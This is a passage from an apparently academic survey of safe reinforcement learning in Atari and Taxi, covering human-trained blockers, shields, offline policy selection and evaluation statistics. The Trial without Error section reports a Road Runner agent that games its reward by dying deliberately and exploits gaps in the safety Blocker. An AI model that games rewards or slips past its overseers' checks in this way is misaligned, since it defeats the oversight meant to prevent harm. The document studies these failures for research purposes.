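In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent even the first catastrophe. For about four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down game and replaced any action that was about to cause one. The researchers then trained a network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

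| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames earlier.

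The comparison agents received a penalty for catastrophes but had no Blocker after the human phase. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the total reward an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile, but the agents never stopped causing them.

To find out why, the researchers counted how often a trained Pong agent attempted a forbidden move. The rate was 0.012 per episode while the agent was still learning and 0.003 after they switched learning off. It fell to zero when they also made the agent always choose its most probable action. Removing the randomness while learning continued raised the rate to 0.079. The main cause was therefore forgetting, as Lipton and colleagues had argued.

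Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain points by dying. A death at exactly the right moment sends the player back to an easy part of level 1 where points are plentiful. An early Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, which the Blocker failed to prevent. The death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

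An agent that earns reward from an unsafe action can thus find the gaps in a Blocker by exploring. Testers who stopped after 15 million frames would have seen a low death rate and missed the problem.

The method's other weakness is the amount of human labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying three numbers:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

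In Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 16,000 seconds (4.4 hours). The 166 was low because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes constantly. It rose to about 100,000 once the agent had learned to avoid them. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days without a break. Supervising a safer agent in this way therefore takes longer.

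"Trial without Error" considers a rule against walking off ledges in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent at the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and a person would have had to watch it for at least a year. The paper suggests ways to reduce this time, such as having the agent look for catastrophes early in training, or calling the overseer only when the agent nears an unfamiliar or dangerous area.

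### Shields computed from rules

Shields work out which actions to block from written rules instead of copying a person. Alshiekh and colleagues explain the method with a water tank that must never run dry or fill up to 100 litres. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, and users draw off up to 1 litre a second. After each change, the valve has to keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The method has four steps:

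1. Write the safety rules in a formal language.
2. Describe, at least roughly, everything the environment might do.
3. Treat the problem as a game against an environment that always makes the worst possible move, and find every state from which the controller can obey the rules forever.
4. At each step, allow only actions that are certain to lead to one of those states.

At 94 litres, the tank is still safe. But if the valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case the tank gains 6 litres and reaches 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. The calculation covers the whole future, so the shield can act long before a violation is visible.

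A shield can remove unsafe actions from the list before the agent chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. The second type also works with a policy that has stopped learning, so testers could add one to a policy learned from recorded data. Either type has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never have learned to avoid the unsafe actions itself.

For Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues wrote two rules. The submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface without a diver while it still has enough oxygen. The shielded agent never broke either rule, and its score was about the same as without the shield. But neither rule covers collisions, which also kill the submarine, so an agent that always followed them could still die often. The shield also read the depth, oxygen level and number of divers directly from the simulator, while the agent received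 only the screen image.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the method's main drawback is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. They argue that this is unavoidable, since otherwise there is no way to know which actions to allow. Two rules about oxygen and divers need only a simple model, but a rule against losing any life would need a model of every enemy in the game.

### Looking five steps ahead in the emulator

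Giacobbe and Kroening avoided writing such a model by using the emulator. Before each move, their shield simulates the agent's preferred action and the next few steps. If the simulation reaches an unsafe state, the shield goes back and tries other action sequences. It then picks the action the agent ranks highest among those that begin a safe sequence. If there is no safe sequence, the shield allows the agent's original choice.

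In the worst case, the shield has to try every sequence of actions. With 18 possible actions, there are about 1.9 million sequences of five steps and 3.6 trillion of ten. The shield usually tries far fewer, because it checks the agent's own plan first and searches further only if that plan is unsafe.

In tests on DQN and IQN, five-step shields made both agents satisfy all the shallow properties in every run, without retraining. The shields also helped with some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs. But with or without the shield, DQN had no safe runs on 26 of the 43 properties, and IQN had none on 21.

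A longer look-ahead would be impractical for many of these unsafe states. In Bowling, the shield would have to search hundreds of frames ahead to prevent a complete miss. Even at one decision every four frames, 200 frames contain 50 decisions, which allow about 10⁶³ possible action sequences.

The more general objection is that this shield needs a perfect simulator of its environment. An emulator can save its state, play ahead and return to the saved state as often as necessary, but a hospital can't do that with a patient. The simulated future also matched the real one exactly in these tests, whereas sticky actions would multiply the number of possible futures the shield has to check.

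Many recent shields with firm guarantees come from work on grid-worlds, where an exact model is easy to obtain. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that automatically generates the model from the grid-world and computes the risk of every action in every state. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) also keep hard guarantees by simulating a model of the environment. They find that looking only a short way ahead can be enough to identify the best path on a grid.

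### Looking ahead in a learned model

If there is no perfect copy, an agent can learn an approximate one from experience. Goodall and Belardinelli did this for Atari with DreamerV2, an agent that learns to predict how a game will continue and trains on those predictions. Before each move, their shield samples 512 possible futures from the learned model. Each future covers 15 steps, and further networks estimate the danger up to step 30, or two seconds of play. If at least 99% of the futures look safe, the agent may act freely. Otherwise, a second policy, trained only to avoid violations, chooses the move.

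They compared DreamerV2 with and without the shield in two games, using the labels from Giacobbe and Kroening.

| Game | Measure | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | Violations during training | 11,726 | 8,579 |
| Assault | Best score | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | Violations during training | 15,697 | 4,889 |
| Seaquest | Best score | 11,400 | 7,040 |

Violations fell by 27% in Assault and 69% in Seaquest. Over 40 million frames of training, the shielded agent still averaged one violation about every 78 seconds of play in Assault and every 136 seconds in Seaquest. Each result comes from a single training run, and best scores are especially noisy, so the rise in score in one game and the drop in the other could be due to chance.

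Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their shield lacks the strict guarantee of earlier ones. They prove a limit on the sampling error. If the model were perfect, an estimate from 512 futures would be off by more than 9 percentage points only about once in 2,000 times. They leave the effect of the model's errors to future work. If the model's training data never showed the gun overheating, it could predict 512 safe futures and be wrong about all of them. The backup policy learns from the same model, so it may make the same mistake.

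Small risks can also add up, as with the shield of Galesloot and colleagues. An agent with a 1% risk of a violation every two seconds could pass the test each time and still have only about a 5% chance of playing for ten minutes without a violation. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023), a fuller version of the work, reports better performance than other safety-aware methods on a set of Atari games.

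Their later method deals with accumulated risk directly. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, set a risk limit for the whole episode and divide it among the steps. If the total is 5% and an episode has 1,000 steps, an action may carry a risk of at most 0.005%, assuming the backup policy takes over afterwards. The strength of the guarantee depends on what is known about the environment:

| What the shield uses | Guarantee |
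|---|---|
| The exact transition probabilities | Safe from the start of training |
| Probabilities estimated from counts | Safe with a stated level of statistical confidence |
| No model, only a learned estimate of risk | The estimate eventually becomes correct |
| A neural network model | Safe if the network's predictions are well calibrated |

The first three guarantees apply to problems small enough to represent in a table. Only the last would matter for Atari, but it assumes the condition that a tester would most want to check.

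Other work from 2026 makes similar compromises. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that looks 100 steps ahead in an estimated model and is rebuilt every 1,000 episodes. Its tests count unsafe episodes during training, since a shield based on early estimates can fail to prevent some. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, address the short look-ahead of shields without a full model. Their method learns the probability that a whole sequence of actions will finish safely from single-step safety signals. They report considerably safer training in LogiCity, a simulated city, with no loss of task performance.

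### Guardian

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines an action filter with learning from both recorded games and new play. A learner proposes an action, and a guardian replaces it with the nearest permitted one if it is forbidden. Only the action taken enters the new data. The method also ignores forbidden actions in the next state when it updates its Q-values.

Cai and colleagues tested the importance of the second change on three games by keeping the filter but letting forbidden actions back into the updates. The time before the first violation stayed about the same, but the agent's score collapsed partway through training. This was probably because the network overrated forbidden actions, which the filter keeps out of the new data, much as offline learners overrate actions missing from their data.

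In Seaquest, the full method played for a median of 9,634 steps before its first violation, or about 11 minutes at 15 decisions a second. The best competing method, a shield that uses a trained classifier, played for a median of 4,156 steps, or about 5 minutes. After 100,000 steps of new play in each of 26 games, the full method's average score was 302% of the human level and its median score was 125%.

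The safety result is hard to interpret because the filter relies on a given rule for which actions are allowed in each state, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers wrote that rule for any game. If the rule covered every violation, there would be no first violation to time, so the filter must miss some violations that the test measures. "Nearest" is also unclear for a joystick, since firing isn't obviously closer to moving left than to moving up.

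The paper also appears rushed. Two of its figures still have the placeholder caption "ready to fill", and the method's Seaquest score is 7,245 in one table and 3,062 in another, with no explanation.

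## Choosing a policy offline and reporting the result

Almost every method described so far has settings to choose, such as SPIBB's visit threshold, CQL's penalty strength or the bounds in rerouted behaviour improvement. Different settings produce different policies from the same data, so the tester has to decide which policy to use and which score to publish. With a simulator, the easiest way is to run all the policies and keep the best, but a clinic that has only its records can't do that.

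### Tuning by playing the game

Most papers on offline learning train on fixed data but report the settings that scored best in the environment, as Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* Their example is CQL, whose designers built on online algorithms that researchers had already tuned in the same environments, then chose the step size by running the learned policies.

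This matters because some methods work only in a narrow range of settings. RaMDP, for example, needed a very precise penalty setting in the grid-world of Laroche and colleagues, and someone without a simulator would have had little chance of finding it.

A test result therefore depends on what the tester could do before choosing a policy:

| Regime | Before choosing, the tester may | Typical case |
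|---|---|---|
| No trials | Use recorded data only | A treatment policy that nobody has tried on patients |
| Stated budget | Run the candidates for a fixed, published number of episodes | A robot laboratory with a few days of machine time |
| Unlimited trials | Run every candidate until its average score is clear | A simulator or a video game |

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) draw similar distinctions in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*. They add two cases in which the choice continues after deployment. The user may keep switching between policies, or may keep training one of them, as in the MinAtar experiments. They say that many researchers who describe their work as offline use an indefinite number of online trials and rarely disclose it. This makes published scores hard to compare, because one method may score higher only because its designers tuned it more.

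### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a tester trains 20 policies that all have a true expected score of 100, and measures each with a standard error of 10. The highest measurement will be about 119 on average, compared with about 112 for 5 policies and 125 for 100. If the tester tries 20 settings of a new method and 5 of an old one, the new method's best score will therefore be about seven points higher on average, even if the methods are identical.

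Reporting the best of 20 checkpoints from a single training run has the same effect. Omi and colleagues avoid this by scoring only the final checkpoint of each run, over 100 episodes.

Running the chosen policy again on fresh episodes removes the bias, and in the example the new measurement would average 100. But a retest doesn't remove the other advantage of a simulator. Suppose the 20 policies really differ, with true scores averaging 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the tester can measure them exactly. The best one again scores about 119, but now a retest gives the same score. That score is correct for anyone who can try all 20 policies, but someone who had to pick one blindly would get 100 on average.

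Both effects are usually present. If the true scores and the measurement errors each have a standard deviation of 10, the winner's measured score averages about 126 and its true score averages about 113.

### Ranking policies by estimated value

Without trials, the obvious approach is to estimate each policy's value from the record and choose the highest. Importance sampling or density ratios can supply the estimates, but most of the experiments below use fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which works as follows:

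1. Start with any guess at the policy's Q-values.
2. For each recorded transition, calculate a target: the reward plus γ times the current Q-value of the action the policy would take in the next state.
3. Fit a table or a neural network to these targets.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the Q-values settle, then average the values of the policy's actions in the starting states.

For the courier who goes by road and then continues, every Q-value starts at 0. The first pass gives 10 for continuing from Halfway and −1 for taking the road from the depot. On the second pass, the target for the road is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which is correct.

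FQE doesn't take a maximum over actions, so it is less prone to overestimation than Q-learning. But it still extrapolates values for actions missing from the data, and its estimates can grow without limit. Liu and colleagues rejected any policy whose estimate was more than 100 points above the highest possible return.

A researcher with a simulator can check a ranking of candidate policies by estimated value against their true values. Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders and is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Regret at k is the true value of the best candidate minus the true value of the best policy among the k with the highest estimates. Researchers often divide it by the gap in true value between the best and worst candidates, so that 100% means the worst possible choice.

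An estimator can have a high rank correlation and still have high regret. Suppose it ranks 100 policies correctly except that it puts the worst one first. The rank correlation is 0.94, but regret at 1 is 100%. Regret at 2 is zero because the best policy is second on the list.

In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) tested this approach on ten simulated control tasks, including ones with a robot arm and a humanoid that sees through a camera. For each task they trained 256 policies using behaviour cloning, CRR and D4PG, then ran each policy for 100 episodes to find its true value. Behaviour cloning and CRR keep the policy close to the recorded actions, while D4PG can choose any action with a high estimated value.

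The Q-values from training were too high on every task, and D4PG's were the most inflated. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies had the highest Q-values but performed the worst. Re-evaluating all the policies with FQE greatly reduced the overestimation. For behavior cloning and CRR, the rank correlation was then above 0.9 on most tasks, and regret at 5 was often close to zero. The ranking remained poor for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. Cautious training therefore also makes policies easier to evaluate from logged data.

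Paine and colleagues conclude that offline selection is achievable. But someone who relies on a low regret at 5 still has to run enough trials to measure five policies accurately. FQE also has its own settings, such as network size. The rankings changed little with FQE's training length, but the researchers describe choosing its other settings as an open problem.

### From a Taxi check to five Atari games

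Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to avoid this circularity with a selection method that has no hyperparameters. Most offline learners produce Q-values along with a policy, and the optimal policy's Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. A tester could therefore choose the candidate whose Q-values come closest to satisfying it on the recorded data.

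Random outcomes make this check less reliable. Suppose an action ends the episode and gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. The correct Q-value is 5, but every recorded reward differs from it by 5, so the average squared error is 25. In longer episodes, the size of this extra error depends on the candidate's estimates for the next states, so a candidate whose estimates are all nearly the same can have a lower error than an accurate one.

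Their method, BVFT (batch value-function tournament), averages out much of the chance variation. It compares the candidates two at a time and groups recorded state-action pairs if each candidate gives them about the same value. It then averages the targets (the reward plus the discounted value of the next state) within each group and measures how far each candidate's values are from these averages. A candidate's score is its largest error in any of these comparisons. The method tries several group widths and keeps the one with the lowest error, so the user doesn't have to set the width.

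Zhang and Jiang used Taxi as a sanity check, with both the 500-state game and a 2,000-state version similar to the endless taxi. The candidates came from Q-learning with different learning rates and training lengths. Because Taxi is so small, the researchers could compute two ideal rankings that nobody could produce from data alone. One ordered the candidates by their distance from the best policy's true Q-values, and the other by their exact Bellman error. BVFT performed about as well as both and sometimes better. Choosing at random, or choosing the candidate with the highest average Q-value, did so much worse that the results were outside the graph's range.

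An estimate can outperform these exact quantities because neither measures how well the policy plays. Liu and colleagues give the example of multiplying all the correct Q-values by 100. The Bellman error becomes enormous, but the highest-valued action in each state stays the same, so the policy is still the best one. In an Atari game, poor results could have come from bad estimates or a bad criterion. The Taxi check separates the two because the criterion is available there without estimation error.

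The Atari test used Pong, Breakout, Asterix, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In each run, the methods ranked 10 or 15 candidate policies using a random sample of recorded transitions. BVFT with 50,000 transitions did almost as well as FQE with a million, and FQE got much worse with less data. Picking the policy with the highest average Q-value worked in Pong but failed badly in Seaquest.

Zhang and Jiang had to choose a network for FQE, and they used the design that had produced the best policy in Asterix. This choice helped FQE by using information from the game itself, so BVFT's advantage in data is probably not due to a poor configuration of FQE.

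BVFT needs at least one candidate with reasonably accurate Q-values. On three simulated robots, no candidate met this condition, and no method without settings to tune consistently beat random choice. Zhang and Jiang then ran FQE on every policy with several settings and used a variant of BVFT to choose among the results. This roughly matched or beat the best single FQE setting, which partly solves the problem that Paine and colleagues left open.

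### When choosing needs less data than evaluating

Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, choosing the best policy is no easier than finding out how good each one is. Suppose a policy's value lies between 0 and 100, and we have a method that reliably picks the better of two policies. We let it choose between our policy and one that always collects 50 points. If it picks ours, we raise the other policy's score to 75, and if not, we lower it to 25. Seven such choices narrow our policy's value to within one point. Any reliable method of choosing can therefore be used to evaluate policies, so in general it can't need much less data than evaluation does.

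With A actions and H steps, the number of episodes needed in the worst case grows like A^(H−1). For six actions and 13 steps, about the length of an average trip under Taxi's best policy, that is 6¹², or about 2.2 billion. The bound comes from environments in which only one exact sequence of rarely tried actions leads to the reward. Taxi is far easier, but a guarantee for every environment of its size would have to include these harder ones.

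Selection can need much less data in favourable cases. If all the candidates are equally good, for example, any choice is right, however hard it is to estimate their value. Choosing by Bellman error can also need less data than FQE, but only if the data cover the best possible policy as well as the candidates, and at least one candidate has Q-values that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation. If no candidate does, more data won't help, and the tester usually can't check offline whether one does.

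Liu and colleagues built a selection method called IBES on this idea. It trains a network to predict each candidate's Bellman error. The network's targets stay fixed, so the tester can choose its size by checking its predictions on held-out data, as in ordinary machine learning. FQE's targets change on every pass, which makes such a check much harder to interpret.

On two small control tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a jointed arm, IBES often did better than FQE when data were scarce. FQE sometimes greatly overrated one bad policy, while IBES sometimes chose a policy with a small Bellman error but mediocre performance. Using FQE to pick ten candidates and IBES to choose among them worked consistently well.

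On Atari, Liu and colleagues found that neither FQE nor IBES consistently beat picking a policy at random. They sampled a million transitions per game from the DQN replay data for Breakout and Seaquest, trained CQL policies on one half, and used the other half for selection. In Breakout, when all the candidates came from early in training, IBES tended to choose the least trained ones because their Q-values were still small, which made their errors small too.

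This seems to contradict the success of BVFT, which Zhang and Jiang had also tested on Breakout and Seaquest, but the new Atari comparison did not include BVFT and used different candidates. Zhang and Jiang varied the network, the learning rate and the length of training, whereas Liu and colleagues varied only the length of training and CQL's penalty, and separated early policies from late ones. Very different candidates are easier to rank. Papers that claim a selection method works on Atari therefore need to describe the candidates and report how well a random choice would have done.

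### Spending a small number of trials

In many applications, the tester can run a few policies before making the final decision. Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, cite testing on real robots and showing a recommendation system to a small share of users. Their method starts with FQE estimates, then chooses which policy to run next, one episode at a time.

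The combined estimate weights each source of evidence by its precision. Suppose the FQE estimate for a policy is 80 with a standard error of 20, and single episodes have a standard deviation of 40. The FQE estimate then carries as much weight as 40²/20² = 4 episodes. If five trial episodes average 110, the combined estimate is (4 × 80 + 5 × 110)/9, or about 97.

The method also assumes that policies which choose similar actions have similar values. In Atari, it measures the distance between two policies by how often they choose different actions in the recorded states. A good episode for one policy also raises the estimates for similar policies. The method next runs the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the current estimate plus an allowance for uncertainty.

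For each of three Atari games, the researchers trained 210 policies with six offline methods. Each experiment used a random 200 of these policies and was repeated 100 times. At every budget tested, choosing by FQE alone gave lower regret than ignoring FQE and dividing the episodes equally among the policies. This is plausible, since a budget of 100 episodes is too small to run each of 200 policies even once. The combined method had lower regret than both after a small number of episodes.

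Removing any of the three parts (the FQE estimates, the similarity between policies, or the active choice) generally made the results worse. But the starting estimates have to be reasonably accurate. On a set of control tasks, some estimators, including importance sampling, were so inaccurate that it might have been better to ignore their estimates.

On a real robot arm that stacks objects, the method beat FQE within 200 evaluations. Each evaluation consisted of one attempt with each of five groups of objects, for a total of up to 1,000 attempts. Konyushkova and colleagues assume that the robot's hardware stops anything dangerous. Without such protection, the trials are risky, and a rule that favours uncertain policies will run some bad ones. A safety test should therefore count the harm done during selection as well as afterwards.

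The size of the budget can also decide which learning method looks best. Suppose method A produces policies with true scores averaging 80 and a standard deviation of 5, depending on the settings. Method B's policies average 60 with a standard deviation of 20. If the tester can measure each policy exactly, the best one found has these expected scores:

| Policies tested | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
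| 1 | 80 | 60 |
| 5 | 86 | 83 |
| 10 | 88 | 91 |
| 20 | 89 | 97 |

A paper that reports only the last row would recommend method B, even to a reader who can't test anything and would do far better with A. *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) therefore proposed that researchers report how a method's score changes with the number of online evaluations. According to Jackson and colleagues, the paper concluded that behaviour cloning outperformed the other methods it compared. It also assumed that each evaluation measures a policy's performance accurately, which in practice takes many episodes.

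Jackson and colleagues count single episodes instead. They define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each setting, so researchers can't quietly use a different range for every task. Their protocol has two stages:

1. Draw 20 combinations of settings at random from the range, train a policy with each, run every policy for many episodes and save the returns.
2. Draw 8 of the 20 policies and simulate a selection with a limited budget. Each trial draws one saved return, and a standard rule decides which policy to try next. After each trial, note the true average of the policy that currently looks best. Repeat 500 times.

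The result is a curve of expected score against the number of trial episodes. The second stage needs no further training or play, so anyone with the saved returns can examine other budgets.

They applied the protocol to ten methods on nine datasets from simulated robots and mazes, none of them from Atari. No method did well on every dataset. ReBRAC had the top score at one or more budgets on five datasets, and IQL did on four. Outside the locomotion tasks, three methods that learn a model of the environment never ranked above sixth and failed to beat behaviour cloning. Their designers originally tested them only on locomotion.

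Some of the curves dipped, meaning a few more trials led to a worse choice. A group of "distractor" policies caused this, with a lower average but a higher maximum than the best policies. Suppose one policy always returns 90 and three others return 120 or 20 with equal probability, for an average of 70. After one episode each, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one of the three has returned 120, and the tester then prefers the wrong policy. Only further trials reveal its low returns. This kind of error is especially dangerous because testing with few trials favours policies whose failures haven't happened yet.

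### Seeds, episodes and intervals

Scores vary between training runs and between episodes of the same policy, and more episodes reduce only the second kind of variation. If training runs have a standard deviation of 20 and episodes one of 30, the standard error of the overall mean is

√( 20²/runs + 30²/(runs × episodes per run) )

With 3 runs of 20 episodes each, the standard error is 12.2 points. Ten times as many episodes per run would reduce it only to 11.6, but spreading the original 60 episodes over 10 runs would reduce it to 7.4. The 95% confidence interval would narrow even more, from about ±52 points to ±17, because an estimate of the variation between runs is very uncertain when it comes from only three.

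The choice of settings usually matters more than the random seed. In the study by Omi and colleagues, scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations of method and dataset, though the two kinds of variation were similar among the best quarter of settings. They recommend trying 25 to 50 settings. They tried about 200 for each combination and scored each setting over 100 episodes, or about 20,000 episodes per combination. Their rankings, including filtered cloning's first place on Atari, therefore apply when trials are unlimited.

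They also show that the winner can depend on the choice of tasks. They drew random groups of 10 from their 57 continuous-control datasets, and in about a quarter of the groups the overall winner lost first place because of the same kind of selection luck. With groups of 20, this happened about 15% of the time. Researchers should therefore choose their tasks before they see any results.

A confidence interval also has to measure the kind of variation the claim is about. The 100 Atari experiments by Konyushkova and colleagues each used 200 of the same 210 policies, so any two experiments shared at least 190. Jackson and colleagues drew all 500 simulated selections for a given method and dataset from the same 20 policies. Intervals over such repetitions show how much the selection procedure's results vary for a given set of policies, but not how much they would change with new training runs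 or a new game.

### Averages and worst cases

Omi and colleagues combine scores from many games using two statistics that a group led by Rishabh Agarwal recommended in 2021. The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of the scores. The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target score, with scores above the target counted as zero shortfall.

Suppose a method's normalised scores in eight games are 5, 20, 60, 70, 100, 130, 200 and 3,000%. The table shows the effect of replacing the two lowest scores with −100%, which is far worse than random play.

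| Statistic | Original scores | Two lowest at −100% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 448% | 420% |
| Median | 85% | 85% |
| IQM | 90% | 90% |
| Optimality gap, target 100% | 31% | 59% |
| Lowest score | 5% | −100% |

The single score of 3,000% dominates the mean. The interquartile mean (IQM) solves that problem, but it isn't affected by how bad the lowest quarter of scores is, so it can't support a claim about safety. The optimality gap almost doubles, but it doesn't show whether the shortfall comes from one disastrous score or many slightly low ones. A safety paper needs to report the lowest scores as well.

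The same problem arises with costs. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) describe a method that learns from recorded data to earn reward while keeping total cost under a limit. They first tested it on a grid-world where they could compute the best permissible policy exactly. The method stayed within the limit and earned only slightly less reward than that policy, and the gap disappeared as the agent's moves became more predictable.

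They then tested it on 38 simulated tasks, with three seeds, three cost limits and 20 episodes per evaluation. They divided each cost by its limit and called a policy safe if the average was no more than 1. Their method averaged 0.77 ± 0.16 on a driving task and 0.79 ± 2.10 on a task where a robot has to press buttons, so it counted as safe on both. A competing method averaged 1.05 ± 0.08 on another task and counted as unsafe.

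Costs can't be negative, so if they average 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, at least one result must have been more than four times the limit. Averaging over different limits can also hide violations. A method with costs of 1.5, 0.6 and 0.3 times the limit under three different limits averages 0.8, although it exceeded the first one. The label "safe" is accurate here for an average constraint, but readers need a separate percentage for each limit to know how often the agent exceeded it.

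### A protocol for one Taxi test and one Atari test

The following protocol tests whether a method can improve on recorded behaviour when the user has to choose the method's settings from the recorded data. Its numbers are suggestions, but the tester should fix them before training anything.

| Step | Taxi | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Taxi-v4 with rain, without fickle passengers; γ = 0.99 | 12 named games with sticky actions; episodes end when the game is over |
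| Data | 1,000 separate datasets of 1,000 trips | A million transitions from each of the five DQN Replay runs per game, spread over all stages of training |
| Recorded player | The best policy, with 20% of actions random | DQN agents during training |
| Baseline | The recorded player | The average recorded score and a clone of the recorded play |
| Candidates | 8 random settings from a fixed range | 8 random settings from a fixed range; final checkpoint only |
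| Use of data | 70% of trips for training, 30% for selection | 70% of episodes for training, 30% for selection |
| Selection | FQE with a table | FQE with a network tuned on two other games |
| Trial budgets | 0, 10 and 100 trips, and unlimited | 0, 10 and 100 episodes, and unlimited |
| Final score | Exact expected return, plus 10,000 new trips | 400 new episodes |

For each budget, the tester reports the chosen policy's score and regret, alongside the regret of choosing at random among the eight candidates. The main result is the one without trials. Comparing it with the result for unlimited trials shows how much of the method's potential score a user without a simulator would lose. Publishing the return of every episode lets other researchers calculate results for other budgets.

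In Taxi, the method passes if the chosen policy's exact return is at most 0.5 points below the recorded player's for at least 95% of possible datasets. The tester can claim this with 95% confidence if the method fails on no more than 38 of the 1,000 datasets. The report should also give the mean return and the average return over the worst 1% of datasets. From the new trips, it should give the average return over the worst 5% of trips and the number of illegal pick-ups and drop-offs. The worst-trip average is informative because rain causes some unlucky trips even under a fixed policy. The fickle-passenger setting is left off because it would break the Markov assumption that the exact values depend on.

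For Atari, the tester reports the results for each game, then the interquartile mean (IQM) and the optimality gap across games, with confidence intervals computed by resampling the five recorded runs within each game. The average over the worst 5% of episodes is calculated from 20 episodes per policy. If the claim is about unsafe states, the tester also publishes the rules that define them and counts violations per hour of play, including violations during the trial episodes.

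Five datasets per game are too few for the Atari test to establish the baseline condition for any one game. Even if the method beats the baseline on all five, its failure rate could be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Success on all 60 datasets from the 12 games would lower that limit to just under 5%, but only if the datasets are independent and the failure rate is the same in every game.

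## What success in Taxi or Atari says about real-world risk

A careful test can show that a method improves on recorded play in Taxi or in a dozen Atari games. A hospital wants to know whether the same method would lower the risk to its patients. To get from one to the other, we have to assume four things:

1. The test score captures the harm that matters.
2. Methods fail in the test for the same reasons as in use.
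3. The data, the tuning and the access to a simulator match those available in use.
4. A few environments stand for the rest.

If all four hold, a good test result is a good reason to expect lower risk, but if one fails badly, a method can pass the test and still be dangerous.

### Does the score include the harm?

In Atari, higher-scoring agents tend to be safer, but the score accounts for only about half of the variation in safety. Some kinds of harm don't affect the score at all. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that watches a game through a camera and plays it with a real joystick. In early tests, the robot's jerky movements wore out the joystick, and the plastic gears in its motors wore down too. The game awards no points for sparing the equipment, so an agent that learned from points alone would have had no reason to move more gently.

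The researchers fixed the problem by fitting metal gears, smoothing the motor control and adding a reflex that stops a motor when its current exceeds 1,200 milliamps. The robots then learned six games over nearly 145 hours without human intervention. The reflex is a simple shield, and like the shields for Atari games, it depends on someone knowing which danger to guard against.

Defenders of the benchmarks can fairly reply that a test doesn't have to contain the real harm. Lost lives and forbidden tiles stand in for it, and the experiments test whether a method keeps harm low when given a correct measure of it. But users must still supply that measure. Haroon and Fleming (2026) point out in *Certified Safety Curation* that benchmarks supply a cost for every step, while in practice the hard part is writing the cost function. In a clinic, for example, someone would first have to decide how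 many hours of low blood pressure are as bad as one unnecessary dose of a drug.

### Trained agents in slightly altered games

The standard Atari test trains and scores an agent in the same game, so it can reveal failures caused by scarce data, poor estimates or forgetting, but not those caused by a change in the environment. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) makes it possible to test for these by overwriting values in the console's memory to alter the games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) uses a larger version of the software to test six kinds of agents, most of them trained by other groups. Most of the changes make a game easier or leave it about as hard as before, so greater difficulty can't explain a big drop in score.

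The table shows typical scores before and after a change for three of the agents. IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of a game at once and uses a more complex network than the other two.

| Game | Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
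| Freeway | All cars stand still | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or falling coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved three pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Breakout | All bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |

In Pong, the opponent's paddle normally follows the ball, so its height shows roughly where the ball is. Many agents learn to rely on that paddle instead of the ball, and they miss the ball when the paddle stops moving. Maps of which parts of the screen influence an agent's decisions don't reveal this, because they highlight the ball and both paddles.

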